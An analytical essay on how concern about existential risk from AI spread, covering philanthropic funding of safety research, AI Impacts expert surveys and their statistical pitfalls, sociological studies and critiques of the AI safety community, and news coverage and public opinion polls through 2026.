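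The figure also exaggerates the separation. Co-authors share at least one paper, and the phrases in that paper help determine both their labels, so they would tend to get the same label even if nobody considered the divide when choosing a colleague. The study's statistical tests shuffle the labels or the links at random, which doesn't remove this effect. The two groups are probably separate, though less so than 83.1% suggests.

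Part of the reason is a disagreement about priorities. Many ethics researchers think that work on remote risks takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now, while some safety researchers think that demands for justice are too vague for engineers to carry out.

### What the money bought

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is one of the clearest cases of the network paying for academic research. Stuart Russell started it in August 2016, two months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave it about $11.4 million more in 2021.

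Some of the centre's best-known work treats a person and a robot as players in a game. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is. If she makes herself coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make coffee for her, not to want coffee for itself. Its uncertainty about what she wants gives it a reason to watch her and ask questions, and the same uncertainty can make a machine leave its off switch alone.

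Russell had begun to form his opinions in the 1990s, so the money did not buy them, but it did help him train students who worked on safety and took the subject to other institutions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, Rohin Shah joined DeepMind, and Micah Carroll, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", went to OpenAI. Without the grants, Russell would presumably still have trained some such students, but fewer.

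Companies soon had their own reasons to fund this research. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. They trained a network to predict the answers and rewarded the robot for behaviour that the network predicted people would like. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, although nobody had written down what a good backflip was. OpenAI later used the method on language models, and it helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public to use.

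A company could therefore pay for this research without fearing extinction. Some of the growth in safety papers is product development, and critics call it "safetywashing" when researchers present ordinary improvements as safety. The history also complicates the rival explanation that progress in AI caused the concern, because people worried about superintelligence helped invent a method that made AI more useful.

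Company teams can study the most capable models, which universities usually can't, and they build things faster than a university centre with a five-year grant. But they depend on their employer's priorities and are easier to close. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to align a superintelligence within four years. By the end of May 2024 both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

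Early donations probably explain who was ready to do this work when companies began hiring, but they explain much less about the number of papers published after 2020, when companies and ordinary academic funders were paying for much more of the research.

### What researchers said when asked

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and 170 answered. On average, the respondents gave an 18% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would lead to an existential catastrophe. This result depended heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom asked, since the average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI but only 8% among the most-cited AI researchers.

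Most later figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that began at MIRI. The network has therefore run most of the surveys that people cite as evidence of what experts outside it believe. AI Impacts has published data and code, so outsiders can check Grace's calculations, but she and her colleagues chose the questions.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences. The survey took place two years after *Superintelligence* came out. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. But only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely.

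The median was again 5% in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which notes that Zhang and colleagues had found 2% with a similar question. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Grace's team invited researchers from six conferences and journals instead of two. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the survey's general question on extinction word for word and gives a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

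AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers answered in December 2024, so the results cannot reflect the Hugging Face attack or other events of 2026.

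| Answers collected | Sample and response rate | Outcome in question | Chance given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups; 31% | "existential catastrophe" from machines that can do most jobs | mean 18% | *Future progress in artificial intelligence* |
| 2016 | 352 from two conferences; 21% | "extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outdo people at every task | median 5% | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* |
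| 2022 | 738 from two conferences; 17% | the same | median 5% | AI Impacts |
| 2023 | 2,778 from six conferences and journals; 15% | future AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| December 2024 | 1,580 from six conferences and journals; 10% before screening | the same as in 2023 | median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |

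### How one sample can give three headlines

After the 2023 survey, people could read that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, that they put it at 16%, or that a third to a half of them put it at 10% or more. All three can be true. Imagine ten researchers who give these answers, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 39, 80

- The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%.
- The mean is 162 ÷ 10 = 16.2%.
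- Four of the ten, or 40%, give at least 10%.

The mean depends heavily on the most worried people. Without the researcher who answered 80%, it would fall to about 9%, but the median would still be 5%. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. IFLScience, for example, reported 5% as the mean.

The median can also mislead, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small change in their views can make it jump. If the two researchers who answered 5% changed their answers to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only one point. Something similar seems to have happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10% but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers became more worried, but by much less than the doubled median suggests.

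### Wording and silence

Grace's team gave different versions of the extinction question to different people. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers criticism of the method, says that the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the others. The version with the higher median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

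Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. In the latest survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Respondents who were asked instead when every occupation could be automated gave a combined date of 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain by the difference between the two milestones, which suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from whichever question they received.

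Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" because it did not say how AI would kill everyone. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers think the risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She is right that someone should ask, but van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to treat the answers as measurements.

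Researchers may report a worry when asked about it that they would not raise themselves. In Grace's 2024 survey, 51% gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance, across three versions of the question. Yet Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. These results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry mostly about other things. In Grace's survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

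"Catastrophe" can also mean much less than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and one very bad hurricane can cost that much. The 272 experts it surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

Nine in ten researchers didn't answer, so the true share in 2024 could differ from the reported 51%. It would be about 5% if none of them would have given at least a 10% chance, and about 95% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace and her colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. However, they could compare people by things like career stage, but not by how much they worry about AI.

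People who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the researchers' mean. A general survey of AI progress should attract a less worried group than an event about extinction. It probably also misses many people at the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

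The surveys are much better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how justified it is. Even a perfect sample would not show whether these researchers know the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record at predicting AGI, and nobody has one at predicting extinction.

### What moved, and when

Researchers' forecasts changed most after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2016, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. Six years later the date was 2059, only two years earlier, although Open Philanthropy had become the field's largest funder in the meantime. In the next survey, fourteen months later and after the two releases, the date was 2047. The wider sample may explain part of this change, but progress in AI is the obvious explanation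 for most of it.

The median estimate of the chance of disaster, by contrast, stayed at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as the expected date came much closer. The new models seem mainly to have changed how soon most researchers, like Hinton and Bengio, thought the danger might arrive. The surveys cannot show where the original 5% came from. The first AI Impacts survey took place after *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference, and in their earlier survey Müller and Bostrom asked different people a different question, so we have no good measurement from before the network's big campaign.

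The best evidence that the network had an effect is that more researchers came to want their field to work on safety. In 2016, 47% thought that AI safety deserved higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) put the figure at 68%, and in the 2024 survey 72% wanted more safety research. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, in the years when *Concrete Problems*, Russell's centre and the company teams were making the subject respectable. But the survey that found 68% had described safety as making AI "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what its operator intends, so some researchers may have wanted it prioritized only because their own systems kept failing.

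This evidence gives little support to the commercial explanation. Anonymous researchers, many of them at universities, gain nothing by exaggerating the danger of a company's product, though they may have absorbed a message that companies were spreading.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. In October 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten points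 either way, which is too wide to tell whether support for a slowdown has grown since 2024.

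## Field studies and critiques of the community

Some social scientists have interviewed people who work on AI safety, and read what they write for one another, to try to learn who first told them about the ideas they hold and which friends they discussed them with. Surveys of researchers' beliefs don't record this. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began such a study in 2022 and published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing and judging knowledge.

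On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began its search for people doing this work with the FTX Future Fund. Funders tend to choose people who share their outlook, so this starting point probably made the community look more united than it was. But the co-authorship figures for safety and ethics papers do suggest a real divide.

How united the community looks also depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, an engineer who removes racial bias from hiring software works on AI safety even if she has never heard of LessWrong. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Ahmed's claim is about a narrower group, and is more plausible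 for people who came to AI through worries about the far future than for everyone who tries to make AI safer.

### Learning what counts as knowledge

Ahmed's team studied the community at four sites, according to a talk notice from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. People can join the community through any of these sites, where they also learn how other members judge a claim.

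Much of the career advice comes from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist website with a large job board. It ranks problems by how important they are, how few people work on them and how much extra effort would help. AI safety used to score well partly because hardly anyone worked on it. A reader who accepted these criteria could choose it as a career without any earlier interest in computers. Ahmed objects that the problem is no longer neglected because so much money has arrived since then. It still looks neglected when its funding is compared with what companies spend on building AI.

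People publish research on the forums without waiting for reviewers. Paul Edwards, who teaches a Stanford class on human extinction, told the Washington Post that the comments work as a kind of peer review, because authors change their text in response. He found the writing very readable but thought it cut out the academic world. Commenters who share an author's assumptions can catch mistakes in the reasoning, but they are less likely to question those assumptions.

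Ahmed also complains that members define AI safety so loosely that they can rarely point to a measurable success. In a companion study, her team asked alignment researchers what they do day to day and how they know they are making progress. The second question is manageable for a particular method, since someone who trains a robot on human preferences can watch whether it behaves better, but it is much harder to answer for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

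Forecasting is easier for newcomers. Students in campus reading groups adjust their p(doom) as they read, which takes no degree and makes opinions easy to compare. Short timelines also make the choice of career feel urgent. In 2024, Ahmed asked what people who expected either utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up. The earliest of those deadlines is 2027. But humanity's survival wouldn't prove someone wrong for giving disaster a 20% chance.

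A funder can use a prize to influence people it doesn't employ, because it chooses the question and the judges. Someone with no qualifications or contacts can win, which helps the community find talent. Entrants who want the money also have a reason to argue in terms the judges already accept.

Studies like this can show how newcomers learn to think like other members, but not what they would have believed if they had never joined. Ahmed's team deliberately left out parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, so it had no comparison group. Interviews are also a poor way to measure how common a view is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, warns that if five of them express a view, the other twelve do not necessarily disagree, because the subject may not have come up.

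Ahmed found that many of her interviewees mainly wanted a place where they could discuss these ideas and be taken seriously, a motive people seldom volunteer when they explain why they changed their minds. She also found most of them very earnest, which is evidence against the view that the concern is only marketing.

Her team says that members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and so will keep influencing the debate about AI. That shows they have access to decision-makers, but not that they change decisions. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepts that the community is politically relevant but is less sure how much it has achieved.

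### Self-taught experts

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) studied effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. For the AI part, they drew on 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with effective altruists, transhumanists and people who study existential risk, and carried out 15 more. One interviewee said that none of the main advocates for these causes had a professional background in them and that "everybody is self-taught". The interviewee's examples were the hedge-fund workers who had started GiveWell, the philosophers who had started a charity that recommended other charities, and Yudkowsky, who had left school early.

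In global health, outside experts could correct effective altruists' mistakes. The effective altruist group Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming pills do after reviewers from Cochrane, a British charity that assesses medical evidence, found serious errors in the figures behind it. Karnofsky thought nobody could do this for AI risk. After his change of mind, he wrote that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Bostrom and MIRI's staff, who had raised the alarm, therefore also became the people to ask whether it was justified.

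He may well have been right about the state of knowledge at the time. Most AI researchers knew how to build systems but had never studied whether a superintelligence would escape control. But his conclusion left a funder with less outside criticism to rely on as the sums of money involved were growing.

Taillandier and colleagues also heard from people who had chosen between AI safety and other work. A computer science student at first resisted the arguments for AI safety because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how much the welfare of future people matters, won him over. A professor said that he might work on AI safety if he were a better person, but that he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students.

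Their interviews are more reliable than their figures. They say Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre $211 million, which is about twelve times the combined total of the 2016 and 2021 grants and looks like a mistake.

### A route through Stanford

A 2019 survey that Taillandier and her co-authors cite found that effective altruists were mostly white, male and between 25 and 34, and that one in five had a connection with a top-20 university. Funders also recruited at such universities. The same July 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News describes how this worked at Stanford, where Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, had started their class on human extinction in 2018. Open Philanthropy later gave them more than $1.5 million to set up the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which pays for student research, holds a conference and sponsors a student group.

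Gabriel Mukobi first heard that AI might wipe out humanity as a second-year student and found it hard to believe. He cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal farming. Then he joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 AI was improving so quickly that he began to believe the warnings. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, with a drawing of a tree. The soil stood for a broad group of students, the roots for the most promising ones, and the trunk for the pipeline that would carry them upwards. Because some people considered the field disreputable, he planned to focus on students and to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors".

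In September he emailed student mailing lists about a seminar on AI safety that counted towards a degree, and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. By the following summer, 100 students had completed the group's introductory or intermediate discussions. Similar groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half.

Open Philanthropy paid many of the students who led these groups. Its university fellowship offered undergraduate organisers up to $80,000 a year, $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses, for a total of up to $194,500 a year. The Washington Post article also says that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline" of talent. This is well above the $330 million that Campos and Schiff give for all its AI risk grants by 2023, so the newspaper must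 have counted more broadly.

Much less is known about where the students went. Mukobi graduated and began a master's degree in computer science. *Field Building Analysis*, an online wiki, reports that 37% of the people who took a 2022 course from the training organisation BlueDot now work full-time on AI safety. If the figure is right, it is high for a short course, but people who sign up are often already looking for such a job. The same wiki puts the whole field at only 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so even a few hundred recruits would matter.

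After ChatGPT came out, recruiters had less persuading to do. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had grown about twentyfold in three years. At Stanford, Edwards still thought climate change was a bigger threat, but because of the new models he came to believe that there should be room to think about AI safety. He expected a postdoctoral researcher to teach alignment the next term as "a regular Stanford class". The network had paid for the first groups and given interested students somewhere to go, but by then much of the interest came from the technology itself.

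### Did poverty relief hide the real aim?

Mukobi came to effective altruism through animal welfare and had moved to working on AI before leaving. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral researcher in Europe, thinks the movement is built to produce this kind of change. As Ahmed summarised her argument on Overthink, "public EA" presents causes that most people find reasonable, such as animal welfare and preventing pandemics, while "core EA" focuses on more contestable ideas, including extinction by AI and transhumanism. The respectable causes attract people who might have been put off by the others. Gleiberman compares the movement's structure to that of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative American lawyers.

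Some evidence supports her. Effective altruism grew up alongside the rationalists, and Karnofsky was already interested in LessWrong's readers in 2010, when his organisation recommended charities for the poor. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement's leaders had become more interested in existential risk, and that this might feel "out of touch" to other members. Ahmed met people who wore the movement's branded clothing but said they didn't really identify with it.

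But Karnofsky published a long attack on the Singularity Institute in 2012 and then explained in public why he had changed his mind, which a leader trying to hide an interest in AI would hardly have done. The researcher at Open Philanthropy also spoke of leaders "having shifted", which suggests that they changed their views rather than concealing them from the start. Mukobi's email is a poor example of the pattern too, because he left out effective altruism and longtermism but told students plainly that AI could cause human extinction, the movement's strangest belief.

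Effective altruists reply that they applied the same method and reached a new answer. William MacAskill argued that giving weight to the far future meant adjusting the movement's measures of how much good an action does, not giving up on evidence. If the measure counts everyone who might ever live, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh saving many lives from malaria today. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the group had funded work on AI because too few others did, in part because those others thought the risk speculative. The reply is weakest in the quality of its numbers, which one donor who gave mainly to malaria charities called "kind of like magic numbers".

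Taillandier and her co-authors attribute the shift towards AI to an argument that the movement never settled. Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of the movement, had reservations about putting existential risk before poverty, and Open Philanthropy deliberately splits its money between causes. This explanation fits the record better than a hidden plan does. Gleiberman is still probably right that the movement's work on poverty had an important effect. It gave the movement a good name and an audience of generous graduates, which people worried about AI could then reach without building their own.

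### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace concern about superintelligence much further back. In a 2024 paper they group seven movements under the name TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (belief in a coming Singularity), cosmism (hope for a transformed humanity spread through space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

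1. Many of the same people and organisations appear in all these movements.
2. The movements share a hope that technology will bring utopia and a fear that it could end everything.
3. Their ideas about intelligence and human improvement descend from early eugenics, which sought to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
4. People acting on these ideas do harm today, by racing to build AGI and by drawing attention away from discrimination.

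The overlap in people is easy to confirm. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson all posted to the Extropians' mailing list, and rationalists and effective altruists later read all three.

The second step is true of some members but not all. Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and now wants governments to ban it, while Thiel thinks people like Yudkowsky threaten progress. Grba (2025), whose *Insidious Imaginaries* is hostile to the field, also grants that neither existential risk studies nor effective altruism is uniform. Gebru and Torres answer that the fear drives members to build AGI before anyone else does. That describes OpenAI's founders well, but it can't explain people who campaign for a treaty to stop everyone from building it.

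Grba gives a better example of a shared idea: Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as well as extinction. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that never develops much further belongs in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Only someone who already holds a transhumanist view of humanity's purpose would find this natural. Readers can reject that part of the definition and still worry about extinction, because they don't need a theory of humanity's potential to think extinction is bad.

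Grba is less convincing on superintelligence itself. He objects that software built to pursue one goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues that the machine would seek power only as a means to its goal, such as counting sand.

Critics who link the movements to eugenics cite their reliance on IQ and passages in *Superintelligence* about selecting embryos for particular traits. They also cite a decades-old message in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. When it surfaced in January 2023, he apologised for the slur but little else, and Mukobi's group stopped giving away his book. This is good reason to examine Bostrom's views on human enhancement closely, but not to think that a machine with badly chosen goals would be safe. Statisticians judge a correlation by the data, even though Francis Galton,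 who introduced the idea of correlation to statistics, also coined the word "eugenics".

Tracing ideas in this way can show where the community got its questions and values, and who might have asked different questions, but not whether its answers are true or how much the public absorbed from people it had mostly never heard of.

### Counting whose harms appear

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro restated the TESCREAL argument and tried to test part of it. They argue that safety researchers count some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere "bias". They had language models sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from about 35 (0.5% of the total) to about 1,290 (6.4%) and overtook papers on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject.

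That result follows partly from the method. Each paper could have only one main category. The definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misuse, loss of control and similar dangers. A paper about racial discrimination would therefore normally be classified as ethics, whoever wrote it. Silva and Oduro can reply that they took their definition of safety from the institutions that set it, and that its narrowness is what they are criticizing. Another of their findings is less circular. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

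The published safety rules of AI companies have a similar gap. Silva notes that most set limits for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. These choices show which harms the companies treat as catastrophic. To argue that concern about superintelligence caused the gap, one would also need reason to think that companies would otherwise have adopted strict limits on discrimination, which cost money too.

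Some prominent people have made remarks that support the critics' case. Max Tegmark, asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but extinction is only a possibility, and people are already suffering the other harms. Levine argued more defensibly that racist algorithms deserve a strong response and have the same cause as the larger danger, since in both cases a system does something its makers did not intend. The critics would answer that some systems discriminate while working exactly as their owners want.

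### Criticism from friends

People who take the danger seriously also criticise the community. Transformer, a news site about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it had little to gain from criticising the circle around its main funder. Transformer argues that safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities but also lost their checks. In the Bay Area and London, funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and partners, so they can easily mistake agreement among themselves for evidence.

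David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who works on safety, collected the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. The last reason is stronger than it sounds, because even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, and that is a long time if AI may soon transform the world. Ordinary peer review is also in poor shape, since some overworked reviewers now hand papers to ChatGPT.

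Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods. A group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, whose scientists hoped to find language and were too ready to see it. The researchers want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

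In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim. Because the sample was small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did all the coding alone. The measure probably makes the field look worse than it is, since other researchers have seldom had time to replicate a result when the paper reporting it is published. However, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly, which counts against the view of the community as a closed sect.

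The same habits can make it harder to win over the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned, argues that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, so the community did reach people outside it, but signing a letter takes far less commitment than joining a campaign.

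## News counts, polls and experiments: what changed in public opinion

Most people have never read a LessWrong post or an alignment paper, so any who have heard of superintelligence probably heard of it from the news. Counts of news stories help date when people heard of it, though few counts separate stories about extinction from those about more ordinary dangers.

### What set off the coverage

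For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The articles were published in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The average rose from 132 articles a month to 842. In their summary, they call this a tenfold rise, but by the monthly averages it is a little over sixfold. Even that may be too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

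They then had software label what was happening in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles containing this language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Combined with the monthly averages, that gives:

- Before: 132 × 37.7% = about 50 articles a month
- After: 842 × 44.8% = about 377
- After, if the share had not changed: 842 × 37.7% = about 317

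More than four-fifths of the increase came from journalists simply writing more about AI, and less than a fifth from a darker tone.

The tone did change, though. Two readers checked 400 of the sentences about danger by hand. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those published before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds of those published afterwards. Much of the danger from AI was fraud and abuse, including cheating in exams and more convincing scam emails. The share of sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI roughly doubled, to nearly 30%. Some of those may have been about extinction, which was not counted separately.

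The study's period ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the second half also includes FLI's pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Two six-month totals cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letter. A more detailed timeline in the Columbia Journalism Review shows that online coverage of ChatGPT took off in January and February 2023, around the time BuzzFeed said it would use the program to create content, Microsoft put a version into its search engine and Google announced a rival. FLI published its letter in late March, too late to have started the surge, but it gave journalists already writing about AI something frightening to report.

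Products had driven earlier coverage too. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which J. Scott Brennen found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about an industry product, initiative or announcement.

Earlier studies reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues found that the first big rise in reporting on AI came around 2014 to 2016. The timing matches the publication of *Superintelligence*, Musk's tweets and the Puerto Rico letter, but it matches the early successes of deep learning equally well. Most of the studies also found the coverage mainly positive. Coverage in those years was still low by later standards. In one of the studies, by Brantner and Saurwein, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018 alone.

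Some of the concern reached the press in these years. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) summarises Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times. They found growing worry about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. They published the analysis in 2017, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain that worry.

In Sweden, a few academics wrote most of the newspaper opinion pieces about long-term AI risk. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 32 as not about risk, and 11 as about hypothetical or existential risks. Academics wrote eight of those 11 and co-wrote another two with people from industry. One mathematician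 wrote four. No politician, charity or academic computer scientist wrote any.

The number of Swedish pieces jumped after ChatGPT's release, but most of the new ones about risk concerned short-term problems. The sample is small, and the researchers divided the pieces among three readers, so a different reader might have sorted some differently. It is still a good example of how a few determined people can get an argument to a country's newspaper readers while most of their colleagues write about other subjects.

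*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model listed the harms in each article and sorted them into categories. Existential risk came fifth of the six categories compared, ahead only of harm to the environment. The order is approximate, since the model put about one in seven test items in a plainly wrong category. The researchers had to add existential risk to their list because the scheme they started from, which was based on the policies of governments and AI companies, didn't include it.

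All of these counts end before 2026. Journalists wrote a lot about the Hugging Face attack and the resignations that followed, but without a count it is hard to say whether coverage peaked higher than in 2023 or how much of it concerned extinction.

### How many people expect extinction

Polls from 2026 put the share of worried Americans anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, mostly because their questions differed. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are compatible, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could think it unlikely and still be concerned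 about it.

In a Politico poll in mid-September, 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* adds these up to 63% and reports little difference between the parties. In The Blaze's breakdown by 2024 vote, however, the same three answers add up to 61% on the right and 72% on the left.

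David Shor of the polling firm Blue Rose Research posted online the 64% figure that circulated that autumn. His post, which thezvi reproduced, includes neither the sample size nor the exact question. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result | Source |
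|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or higher | The Blaze |
| 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| autumn | not given | AI posing a threat to humanity's survival | 64% very or somewhat likely | thezvi |

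These polls all asked different questions, so the rise from 27% in June to 63% or more in September does not show that people changed their minds. Earlier polls had also found large majorities. In 2023, 76% of voters told the AI Policy Institute's pollsters that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

Quinnipiac asked in both March and late September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% of Americans said it would, little changed from March, although the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown had all happened in between. The question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. But the result suggests that many people were already unhappy with AI before the summer. In early March, NBC News found that 57% of voters thought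 its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

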